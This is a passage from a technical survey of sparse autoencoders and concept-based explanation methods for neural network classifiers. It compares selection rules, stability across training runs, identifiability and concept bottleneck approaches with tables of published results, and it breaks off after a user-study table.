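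| Rule | Simple image | Crowded image |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, −1.0 | 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 0.1 |
| ReLU, as with L1 | 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 0.1 |
| TopK, $k=2$ | 3.0, 0.4, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.8, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, two on average | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 1 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.8, 1.5, 0 |

TopK keeps a weak concept in the simple image and drops a strong one from the crowded image. The other two selection rules let the number of active concepts vary.

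The Matryoshka SAE trains one dictionary at several levels of sparsity. In the version from *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), the SAE reconstructs each activation several times from its $k$ strongest concepts, with $k$ rising in powers of two, and the loss sums the errors. The few strongest concepts therefore have to give a rough reconstruction by themselves, and weaker ones add detail. A second version gives extra weight to the errors at small $k$.

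### Measuring the structure of an SAE

Researchers usually describe an SAE with five structural measures, none of which requires concept labels:

- **Active concepts:** the average number of non-zero coefficients in a code, or the share of coefficients that are zero.
- **Unexplained variance:** the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations.
- **Change in predictions:** how often the network's decision differs when it receives $\hat a$ instead of $a$.
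- **Decoder orthogonality:** the average cosine between pairs of concept directions, where 0 is best.
- **Dead units:** the number of concepts that are never active.

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that gives matching images and captions similar vectors. These SAEs had 6,144 concepts for vectors of 768 numbers. To measure how much the rebuilt vectors changed predictions, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's original vectors for ImageNet and then gave it the rebuilt ones. The dead units in the table were counted on the training data, and the other results are from ImageNet.

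| SAE | Zeros in the code | Unexplained variance | Predictions unchanged | Average cosine | Dead units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, $\lambda=0.003$ | 64.9% | 0.4% | 99.4% | 0.003 | 0 |
| L1, $\lambda=0.001$ | 55.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.002 | 0 |
| TopK, $k=64$ | 95.0% | 17.2% | 93.0% | 0.002 | 335 |
| TopK, $k=256$ | 90.0% | 1.1% | 98.7% | 0.003 | 296 |
| Matryoshka | 74.8% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.002 | 22 |
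| Matryoshka, extra weight on small $k$ | 82.9% | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.002 | 4 |

The Matryoshka SAEs were sparser than the L1 ones and more accurate than TopK with 64 active concepts. But with 82.9% zeros, they still use about 1,050 active concepts to reconstruct only 768 numbers, so their accuracy is not surprising, and the code is far too long for a person to read. The shares of zeros may also be inaccurate, since 64 active concepts out of 6,144 should give 99% zeros, not 95%.

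The average cosine is too insensitive for finding duplicates. The 6,144 concepts form 18.9 million pairs, so even if every concept had an exact copy, the 3,072 pairs of copies would raise the average by only 0.0002.

Good structural scores are also weak evidence that concepts are meaningful. Zaigrajew and colleagues named concepts automatically by comparing their directions with CLIP's vectors for words, but found reliable names for only 140 concepts in the Matryoshka SAE with extra weight on small $k$. In Shin and Kim (2026), *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE for sentences had 7.4% unexplained variance, an average cosine of 0.04 and fewer than 1% dead units, yet one of its concepts responded to the football club Ajax, a ship called Ajax and the Greek hero. Tripling the dictionary from 4,096 to 12,288 concepts had lowered the unexplained variance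 by only 1.2 percentage points.

Two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with different concepts. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known concepts, some of them shared between two types of input, like images and captions. They compared an ordinary SAE with one trained to give matching inputs similar codes. Both explained at least 99% of the variance. The researchers then matched the learned concepts to the true ones and measured how closely matched concepts were active on the same inputs. This agreement was 0.29 for the ordinary SAE and 0.52 for the other.

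### Splitting, absorption and composition

Three known failures arise because the loss favours short codes, whether or not the concepts are the ones a person would choose.

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one concept with several more specific ones. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 concepts on an aircraft classifier. The SAE had one concept mainly for business jet windows and another mainly for airliner windows. A smaller dictionary might have had a single concept for windows. Both choices are reasonable, but the measured contribution of "windows" to a decision differs between them.

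Absorption is more misleading. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a language model with a general concept for words starting with L and a specific one for the word "lion". The general concept should be active on "lion" too, but sometimes is not. Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions and "lion" contains both with strength 1. A clean code activates both, for an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "lion" direction instead points halfway between the two original directions, it can represent the word by itself with strength 1.41. This lowers the penalty to $1.41\lambda$, but anyone who uses the general concept to find words starting with L will miss "lion".

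Composition occurs when an SAE merges concepts that could vary independently. For example, six concepts can cover three colours and three shapes, with two active for each object. A dictionary of the nine combinations, such as "red triangle", needs only one active concept per object. It is sparser but larger, and it has no separate concept for the red that red triangles and red circles share. Paulo and Belrose cite work in which a second SAE, trained on the directions of the first, split such concepts into simpler ones.

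More training data would not necessarily prevent these failures, because the misleading codes have a lower loss. The user also has to choose the number of concepts, as with DRSA and CRAFT, and a larger dictionary makes splitting and composition easier.

### Matching the dictionaries of two runs

If an SAE found the network's own concepts, repeated training runs should find the same ones. The order of concepts in a dictionary is arbitrary, so a comparison first has to match them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching $\pi$ with the highest average cosine, and this average is the stability score:

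$$\text{Stability}(V,V')=\max_{\pi}\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}v_i^{\top}v'_{\pi(i)}.$$

Suppose concept A in the first run has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with concepts C and D in the second, and concept B has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1. Matching A with D and B with C gives a stability of 0.8. A simpler method matches each concept to its nearest neighbour, which gives 0.85 but uses C twice. In practice, Paulo and Belrose found little difference between the two methods.

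Two SAEs with 32,768 concepts each were trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed. A concept counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same concept in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the concepts were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 concepts trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the concepts in a typical run had appeared in no other run.

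Larger dictionaries and more active concepts lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, including on the vision model DINOv2, where *Archetypal SAE* reports a stability of 0.71 for L1 and 0.54 for TopK. The paper interprets a value near 0.5 as half of the concepts surviving and the rest being new, but the average alone can't show this, since it would also be 0.54 if every direction had turned by 57°.

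Concepts without a partner can still be meaningful. One run on Pythia had a concept for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An automatically generated description predicted well when the concept was active, yet the concept's best match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss concepts that people would understand. But a clear description is weak evidence that the network uses a concept, because concepts from SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also have plausible descriptions.

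Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less pessimistic results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and checked whether the concepts from one run reappeared in the others. On average, a concept reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their definition of a match was more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because only the concept directions had to match. Most concepts reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

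Removing the stable concepts damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which are active less often. The unstable concepts tended to respond to superficial patterns. Their descriptions mentioned parts of words in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable concepts.

Together, the unstable directions covered a similar subspace in each run, so they were not random either. The SAEs divided that subspace differently. Similarly, in the earlier example of size and colour, the data determined the plane but not the two axes in it. Gerasimov and colleagues also combined the concepts that recurred most often into a new dictionary. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. This is a practical way to get more stable concepts, but it requires training several SAEs first.

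### Tying concepts to the data

An Archetypal SAE tries to improve stability by limiting where the concept directions can lie. Let the rows of $C$ be typical activation vectors, which the method finds by K-means clustering. Each concept direction is a weighted average of these rows:

$$V^{\top}=MC,\qquad M_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j M_{ij}=1.$$

If the typical activations are $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, a concept can be $(1,3)$ or $(2,2)$, but not $(1,-1)$. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each concept, because the clusters do not include the most extreme activations. *Archetypal SAE* used 32,000 clusters from ImageNet for its main experiments.

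On DINOv2, the relaxed version had a stability of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK, and explained almost the same share of the variance (89.3% versus 89.5%). But its dictionary contained near-duplicates, with a highest cosine similarity between two concepts of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) show in *Ablating Archetypes* that the gain in stability came mainly from the starting point. Every Archetypal run started with the same clusters as its concepts, so the dictionaries were identical before training, while each TopK run started with different random directions. To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the rest of the Archetypal method, they also started an ordinary TopK SAE from the clusters. The table shows the distance between two runs (1 minus the stability) and the share of variance explained.

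| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, started from the clusters | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

With the same start, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the Archetypal one and reconstructed activations better. In another test on Pythia, the Archetypal runs started from different random mixtures of the clusters. Their dictionaries became more similar during training, but more slowly than those of ordinary TopK runs. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a concept to the nearest one in the other run was about 0.35 for Archetypal and 0.17 for TopK.

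Brzozowski and Chung tested only rabbit images and one layer of one language model, but their results still seriously weaken the original claim. If two runs start from the same dictionary and barely change it, their agreement doesn't show whether the data would lead different runs to the same concepts. The criticism does not affect the other results for Archetypal SAEs. On collages of four objects, for example, the best single concept detected whether an object was present with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because each collage contains only four of 20 possible objects, so always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time.

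Brzozowski and Chung's own remedy, *Aligned Training* (2026), links the encoder to the decoder by requiring $w_i^{\top}v_i=1$, where $w_i$ is the encoder's row for concept $i$ and $v_i$ is the concept's direction. Adding one unit of that direction then raises the concept's encoder output by exactly 1. With dictionaries of about 65,000 concepts for the language model Gemma 2 2B, this constraint brought the dictionaries of different runs closer together throughout training.

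### Conditions for a nearly unique dictionary

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) asked when two runs must agree. They proved that two runs can learn the same dictionary and still encode an input differently. Suppose both runs learn four directions in a plane: $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, and the directions of $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. The activation $(3,3)$ is 3 units of each of the first two, or about 2.24 units of each of the last two. Both codes are exact and have two active concepts, so two TopK encoders can explain the same input with entirely different concepts.

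If two codes $u$ and $u'$ give the same activation, their difference is invisible to the decoder, which means that $V(u-u')=0$. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring

$$(1-\delta)\lVert r\rVert^2\le\lVert Vr\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert r\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse vector $r$, with $\delta$ below 1. The three directions at 120° fail this test if all three can be active, because $V(1,1,1)^{\top}=0$. In a dictionary with thousands of concepts, there are far too many combinations to check. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the property only for combinations that occur in the data, namely the concepts active on either of two inputs.

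Their main theorem is that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from the order and signs of the concepts, if both also reconstruct the activations well. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The data must also be varied enough that, for example, no two concepts always occur together. When the researchers later formalised the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that one of the assumptions about variety was too weak. They replaced it with a stronger one and kept the conclusion.

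The theorem guarantees agreement between runs, not that the shared concepts are the ones the network uses. It motivated three changes to the TopK SAE:

- **Signed coefficients.** The SAE keeps the $k$ coefficients with the largest absolute values, so one direction can represent two opposites that would otherwise need a concept each.
- **A penalty on overlap.** For a set of $m$ concepts that are likely to be active together, it is the average of $(\lambda_i-1)^2$, where $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of their cosines. Two concepts with a cosine of 0.6 have eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4 and a penalty of 0.36.
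- **An encoder with several steps.** Each step corrects the previous code for interference. In the plane example, where a single step gave two concepts half their true strength, suitable corrections produce 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.88, and approach the correct value of 1.

The "identifiable SAE" (iSAE) uses the first two changes, and a second version adds the third. All models in the table had 4,096 concepts with 40 active. The overlap of active concepts is the intersection over union of the concepts that two runs activate on the same input.

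| SAE | Pythia: error | Pythia: stability | Pythia: overlap | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: stability | DINOv2: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| TopK with signed coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| iSAE with several encoder steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

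On artificial data, the full method was almost perfectly stable, scoring 0.999 compared with 0.606 for TopK. On real activations, no version improved both stability and reconstruction. The iSAE was more stable than TopK but reconstructed the activations less accurately, while the version with extra encoder steps was more accurate but less stable. On Pythia, signed coefficients alone beat the iSAE on both stability and reconstruction. The penalty helped the iSAE most clearly on DINOv2, but even there two runs shared only about 30 of their 40 active concepts (an overlap of 0.585), compared with about 27 for TopK.

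Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to training runs getting stuck in different solutions. The theorem's guarantee is also strongest when reconstruction error is zero, and the actual errors are far from zero. Their TopK baseline had a stability of 0.84 on DINOv2, much higher than the 0.54 in *Archetypal SAE*. The two studies differ in dictionary size and training procedure, and Nelson and colleagues found that stability depends heavily on the procedure. Stability scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

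### From active concepts to a decision

An SAE learns to rebuild activations, not to explain a class, so a concept can be strongly active without affecting the decision. If the logit is a weighted sum of the activations with weights $w$ and a constant $\beta$, it splits into

$$y=\sum_i u_i\,(v_i^{\top}w)+b'^{\top}w+(a-\hat a)^{\top}w+\beta.$$

The first term adds up the concepts' contributions, as in CRAFT. The third term is the part of the logit that the SAE did not reconstruct.

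In the plane example, suppose $w=(0,1)$ and $\beta=0$, with no decoder constant. The one strongly active concept in the code $(2,0,0)$ contributes nothing to the logit, because its direction is perpendicular to $w$. The alternative code $(3,1,1)$ gives the same activation and logit, but its contributions are 0, 0.87 and −0.87, so one concept now appears to raise the logit for the class and another appears to lower it.

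In CLIP, Dhimoïla and colleagues found that a few of the strongest concepts were active only on images or only on captions. Removing all of these one-sided concepts barely changed how well most of the six models they tested could find the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption. This makes sense for a concept with the same strength in every image, because it adds the same amount to every image's match with a caption and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the smallest CLIP model's performance dropped noticeably more, so some of its one-sided concepts probably carried useful information.

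Sharma directly tested the effect on a classifier's decisions. The classifier recognised 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy, and the SAE explained 99.8% of the variance in the classifier's last feature layer. Sharma chose eight concepts with recognisable patterns, such as landing gear and biplane struts, and took the 50 image patches that activated each one most strongly.

| Change | Fall in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
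|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of similar size | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the concept at that position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Remove the concept everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |

The concepts identified regions that mattered, but removing the concepts themselves had almost no effect. Blurring is a much larger change because it hides everything in the region, including evidence that other concepts represent. The effect of removing a concept at a single position must also be small, because this classifier averages 49 positions before it computes the logits. But removing a concept at every position still lowered the logit by only 0.098. This may be because several concepts represent the same aircraft part, which splitting makes likely, so removing one leaves the others in place. Removing groups of related concepts together would test this explanation.

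*Archetypal SAE* compares the concept directions with the read-out weights of each class. It takes the highest cosine for each class and averages these values over classes. With the largest dictionary on the classifier ConvNeXt, TopK scored 0.17 and the relaxed Archetypal SAE scored 0.56. A low score means that no single concept closely matches a class, although several together still might. A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation, because a concept that points exactly along a class's weights scores 1 but only restates that class's logit.

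## Limiting the number of concepts behind one classification

Sharma could remove single SAE concepts from an aircraft classifier without changing any prediction, so the number of concepts active on an image can differ greatly from the number the decision depends on. Readers of an explanation need the decision to depend on few concepts, however large the dictionary is. Several recent methods try to limit that number, but they count it in different ways.

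### Counting the concepts in a decision

Suppose a photograph activates 200 concepts, and only ten of them have a non-zero weight for the class "flicker". Four of the ten contribute 4, 2.5, 2 and 1 to the logit, and the other six add a total of 0.5, which makes the logit 10. The first four contribute 95% of it.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero read-out weights per class. With $C$ classes and weight $W_{ij}$ from concept $j$ to class $i$, it is

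$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\big|\{\,j: W_{ij}\neq 0\,\}\big|.$$

If "flicker" has no other non-zero weights and each remaining class also has ten, the NEC is 10. The NEC depends only on the weights, so it stays the same for a photograph where half of those ten concepts are absent.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead use the number of contributing concepts (NCC). This is the smallest number of concepts that together account for a chosen share of the total absolute contribution, usually 95%, averaged over images and classes. For the flicker photograph it is 4. They object that the NEC also limits the size of the dictionary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total, although one class may need many. For example, peeled pineapples and pineapples in a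 field look different but belong to the same ImageNet class.

Both counts consider one class at a time, but a decision compares all of them. The other 190 active concepts may have weights for other classes and so affect whether the network chooses "flicker". *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur et al., 2025) therefore counts every active concept with a non-zero weight for any class. By this count, a model with an NEC of 5 used about 3,000 concepts for an average ImageNet photograph. The right count depends on which classes the explanation compares. Explaining why the network preferred "tiger" to "tabby cat" takes about ten concepts at an NEC of 5, but explaining why it preferred "tiger" to all 999 alternatives may take thousands.

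### Why random concepts can classify well

Accuracy is only comparable between models that use the same number of concepts, because a model with enough concepts can be accurate even if the concepts are meaningless. In the two-unit example from the beginning, the flicker logit was $3z_1-z_2$. Two arbitrary mixtures of the units, $r_1=2z_1+z_2$ and $r_2=z_1-2z_2$, add up to this logit, so a model that used them as concepts could reproduce it whatever we named them.

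Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. For $k$ random directions in a layer with $d$ units, the expected squared error of the best linear read-out satisfies

$$E(k)\le\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac kd\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{for } k<d,$$

and is 0 for $k\ge d$. Here $w$ contains the weights of the original linear classifier, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. A limit on the NEC prevents each class from combining hundreds of random directions in this way.

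The table compares random concepts with two concept bottleneck models. LF-CBM takes its concepts from a language model, and VLG-CBM also uses an object detector to find them in the training images. The averages cover six NEC levels from 5 to 30.

| Concepts | Birds (CUB), NEC 5 | Birds, average | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.9% | 73.4% | 41.5% | 62.0% |
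| LF-CBM | 53.5% | 69.1% | 60.3% | 67.9% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.0% |

On ImageNet, the stricter limit widens the gap between random and real concepts. On birds, random concepts beat LF-CBM even at an NEC of 5, probably because the underlying network had already learned to separate the same 200 species. With CLIP as the underlying network, random concepts reached only 25.4% on birds.

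But equal counts don't prevent every kind of leakage. VLG-CBM's accuracy on birds hardly changes with the NEC, and De Santis and colleagues found that this is because of how it labels concepts. It assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class. When they replaced the concepts with random words, the model nearly matched the original network's accuracy with an NCC of about 1.5. When they made the labelling ignore class, accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random concepts.

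Their own model uses a language model to name the concepts of an SAE, then trains a bottleneck on them. At an NCC of 5, it reached 73.7% accuracy on birds, compared with 69.1% for the corrected VLG-CBM and 76.7% for the original network. At an NCC of about 10 or more, it did no better than a version of the same model with random words.

### ClassifSAE: training concepts together with a classifier

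Ordinary SAE training doesn't encourage the model to represent the concepts that matter for a classification in a short list. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) introduces ClassifSAE, a method for language models that classify text, which adds this goal to the training.

It starts from one activation vector per text, taken near the end of the language model at the position where the model has gathered the information it needs for the label. A TopK SAE with ten active concepts rewrites this vector as a code $u$. The dictionary has twice as many concepts as the layer has dimensions, but a small linear classifier $g$ sees only a short part of the code, $u_{\text{class}}$. The classifier has to predict the language model's own label $\hat y$, including its mistakes. Training minimises

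$$\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{SAE}}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(u_{\text{class}}),\hat y\big)+\lambda_3\sum_j\sum_{i\notin I_j}|u_{ij}|.$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction loss. The second, the cross-entropy, is low when the classifier gives the language model's label a high probability, so minimizing it pushes the relevant concepts into $u_{\text{class}}$. The rest of the code can hold whatever else the SAE needs to rebuild the activations. Le Bail and colleagues gave the second term 100 times the weight of each of the others.

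The third term limits how often a concept is active. $I_j$ contains the 10% of texts in a batch on which concept $j$ is strongest. In a batch of 500, a concept can be active on 50 texts without penalty, and each further text adds a penalty equal to the concept's strength on that text. Without this term, some concepts were active on a large part of the dataset and strongly correlated with one another.

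After training, Le Bail and colleagues keep only $u_{\text{class}}$, which has about 20 concepts, and set everything else to zero. On AG News, a collection of articles about world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology, two of the concepts they found in the language model GPT-J were "Tech-Corporations" and "Cybersecurity-Spam". Both fit the science and technology category. A reader could not tell from the category label alone whether the model chose it because an article was about a company or a security problem.

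### Complete, faithful and interpretable

Le Bail and colleagues require three things of the concepts and measure each separately.

- **Completeness.** The concepts should be sufficient to recover the model's decisions. The measure, as for other SAEs, is the share of predictions that stay the same with the rebuilt activations.
- **Faithfulness.** Removing a concept should affect the prediction. The measure is how often the label changes, counting only texts where the concept is active. If a concept is active on 5% of texts and its removal changes the label of 40% of those, the score is 40%. Averaged over all texts it would be 2%, which would make a rare but decisive concept look unimportant.
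- **Interpretability.** Texts that activate the same concept should be similar in meaning. A separate language model turns each text into a vector, and the score, ConceptSim, is the average cosine between the vectors of texts that activate the concept. Le Bail and colleagues standardise it, so that 0 corresponds to random pairs of texts and 1 to pairs that are one standard deviation more similar.

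They compared ClassifSAE with ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept, ICA and an ordinary TopK SAE on seven language models and four datasets. ConceptSHAP looks for concepts that recover the model's predictions, and HI-Concept also rewards concepts whose removal changes those predictions. The table averages the published results over the seven models. Its last column is the average activation rate times 20, the number of concepts each method extracted.

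| Method | Labels unchanged after rebuilding | Labels changed by removing a concept | ConceptSim | Active concepts per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 20 |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 6.4 |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 10.1 |
| TopK SAE | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 6.0 |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 1.9 |

ClassifSAE preserves 97% of the labels with about two active concepts per text. Its concepts also had the highest ConceptSim on every model except Llama 3.1 8B, where ConceptSHAP scored slightly higher. HI-Concept was more complete than ClassifSAE and, on six of the seven models, more faithful, but it needed about ten concepts per text. On the seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, removing a concept changed 17.6% of labels with ClassifSAE and 7.3% with HI-Concept.

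Part of the gain in ConceptSim comes directly from the limit on how often a concept is active. If a concept is active on nearly every text, those texts are hardly more similar to each other than random pairs, which is why ICA scores almost 0. The measure also favours concepts about subject matter. A concept for sarcasm could be clear and still get a low score, because people are sarcastic about many different things. Le Bail and colleagues did not ask people to judge the concepts.

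Another experiment tested whether the concepts duplicate one another, as those of the aircraft classifier may have done. Le Bail and colleagues assigned each concept to the category where it was most active, then removed a growing share of each category's concepts. With ClassifSAE, accuracy fell steadily. With the ordinary SAE, accuracy fell less at first, but the drop was just as large once all of a category's concepts were removed, as expected if several of the ordinary SAE's concepts carried the same information.

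ClassifSAE also trains faster than HI-Concept because it never runs the later layers of the language model. On AG News with Llama 3.1 8B, training took 14 minutes, compared with 84 minutes for HI-Concept. But skipping those layers means that training ties the concepts to the model's labels, not to how the model computes them. A concept that predicts the label well could therefore be selected even if the later layers don't use it. The removal test checks for this only after training.

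### SpLiCE: describing an image with a few words

ClassifSAE's concepts still need names. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, avoid the problem by using words as the dictionary. CLIP gives images and texts comparable vectors, so an image vector $z$ can be a sum of word vectors. Their vocabulary contains the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions, after removing near-duplicates. If these vectors form the columns of $V$, SpLiCE finds the code by solving

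$$\min_{u\ge 0}\ \lVert Vu-z\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_i u_i.$$

The method requires no training, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list of concepts. As in CRAFT, the coefficients can't be negative, which makes sense for words because few concepts have a clear opposite. Before solving for the coefficients, Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector, since CLIP otherwise places images and words in separate regions.

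Photographs of curly-coated retrievers were represented as combinations of the concepts "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". For the class "woman" in the CIFAR100 dataset, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts. A manual check found that at least 70 of the 600 images in this class showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

Replacing the original vectors with ones rebuilt from 20 to 35 words per image lowered accuracy from 67% to 66% on a set of scenes, from 90% to 86% on a set of objects, and from 92% to 83% on a third dataset, VOC 2007. The rebuilt vectors were often no closer to the originals than vectors rebuilt from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in CLIP that is unrelated to meaning. Some of that information may instead be meaning that short phrases can't express. Many ImageNet classes, for example, are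 species such as the red-breasted merganser. Accuracy rose significantly when the researchers added the class names to the vocabulary, but a class name doesn't explain why CLIP assigned an image to that class.

SpLiCE selects the words that best describe the image vector, regardless of the decision being explained. A word can therefore be prominent in the description but have little effect on the classification, which is also a problem with ordinary SAEs.

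### Selecting concepts for each image

Schrodi and colleagues make the selection part of the classifier. They first use CRAFT's factorization to find concepts in a trained network (3,000 for ImageNet), then measure the cosine between an image's activation vector and each concept direction. These cosines are almost never exactly zero, so without selection every concept would influence every decision. Their model subtracts a learned offset from each cosine, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A linear classifier with few non-zero weights then computes the logits from the selected values.

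| Model on ImageNet | Concepts affecting the decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 80.9% |
| LF-CBM | 4,238 | 78.1% |
| VLG-CBM, NEC 5 | 3,019 | 78.8% |
| Discovered concepts, no selection | 3,000 | 79.8% |
| Discovered concepts, 42 selected per image | 42 | 79.3% |

Reducing the number of concepts from 3,000 to 42 lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. Because the selection changes from image to image, the model can still use the whole dictionary for unusual pictures. The reduction was smaller on birds, where about a third of the concepts still affected each decision. As $k$ decreased, accuracy fell quickly with random concepts but stayed high with the discovered ones, so using few concepts also limited leakage.

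In early experiments, Schrodi and colleagues found that their models relied too heavily on a single concept. They fixed this by randomly switching off selected concepts during training, which spreads the decision over more concepts. Relying on one concept allowed shorter explanations, but they judged the resulting models to be worse.

### ClasSAE: assigning concepts to classes

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) also uses classes to train an SAE, but its purpose is to find which concepts belong to a class so that one can edit or remove those concepts. The method learns a table $M$ that assigns each concept to some of the classes, with a fixed total number of assignments. The score of a class is the share of an image's active concepts that are assigned to it. If an image activates eight concepts and six of them are assigned to "Siamese cat", the score of that class is 0.75. Training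 raises the score of the correct class relative to the others, which changes both the assignments and the concepts.

On CLIP's vectors for ImageNet, the paper's recommended variant classified 78.9% of images correctly from these scores alone. An ordinary SAE reached 76.0% with a table computed after training. The recommended variant reconstructed the vectors less accurately, explaining 91.0% of the variance, compared with 97.3% for a BatchTopK SAE.

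ClasSAE's explanations are long, with about 380 concepts active on each image. Each of its 16,384 concepts is associated with 40 of the 1,000 classes on average, which gives about 655 concepts per class if every association is treated as all or nothing. One test removes a class's concepts and gives a higher score for damaging that class but not others. The recommended variant scored only 0.06 on this test when 20 concepts were removed, below every ordinary SAE. With 600 removed, it scored 0.52, while the best ordinary SAE scored 0.43. The information about a class is thus well separated from that of other classes but spread over hundreds of concepts.

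ClasSAE also trains on the correct labels, whereas ClassifSAE trains on the model's predictions. If a network mistakes a husky for a wolf, ClasSAE learns to connect the active concepts with "husky", which helps with editing but does not explain the mistake.

### What a short list leaves out

If a model uses many concepts, showing only the largest contributions may not explain its decision. Suppose the five largest contributions to class A sum to 6 and the five largest to class B sum to 5, while the many small ones add 1 to A and 3 to B. The network chooses B by 8 to 7, even though the contributions shown favor A.

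Srivastava and colleagues tested how often this matters by keeping only the five largest weights for each class in four bird classifiers. The predicted species changed for 49% of images with LF-CBM, 81% with LaBo and 98% with LM4CV, but only 0.12% with VLG-CBM, which they had trained with an NEC of 5. A short list of concepts is therefore much more trustworthy if the model was trained to use few concepts.

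A list of concepts that covers 95% of the logit can still omit the ones that decided a close case. In the flicker example, the four main concepts contribute 9.5 of the 10 points. If another species has a logit of 9.7, "flicker" wins only because of the six small contributions.

But longer lists of concepts are not always more complete. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) reports that CRAFT, ICE and two other methods improved only slightly, or got worse on at least one measure, as they found more concepts. Two further methods improved steadily and then levelled off, which suggests a natural place to stop. Extra concepts can also be wrong. *Clarity* (2026) gives the example of an image containing 13 concepts, for which one model selected 20 concepts, 10 of them correct, and another selected 54, of which only 11 were correct.

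### How many concepts people can use

The main evidence on readers comes from a study of 125 people in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022). Three groups saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present. The interface used their answers to score four classes, and took the highest-scoring class as the prediction of the network's choice. A fourth group saw example images of each class instead of concepts.

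| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Network's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

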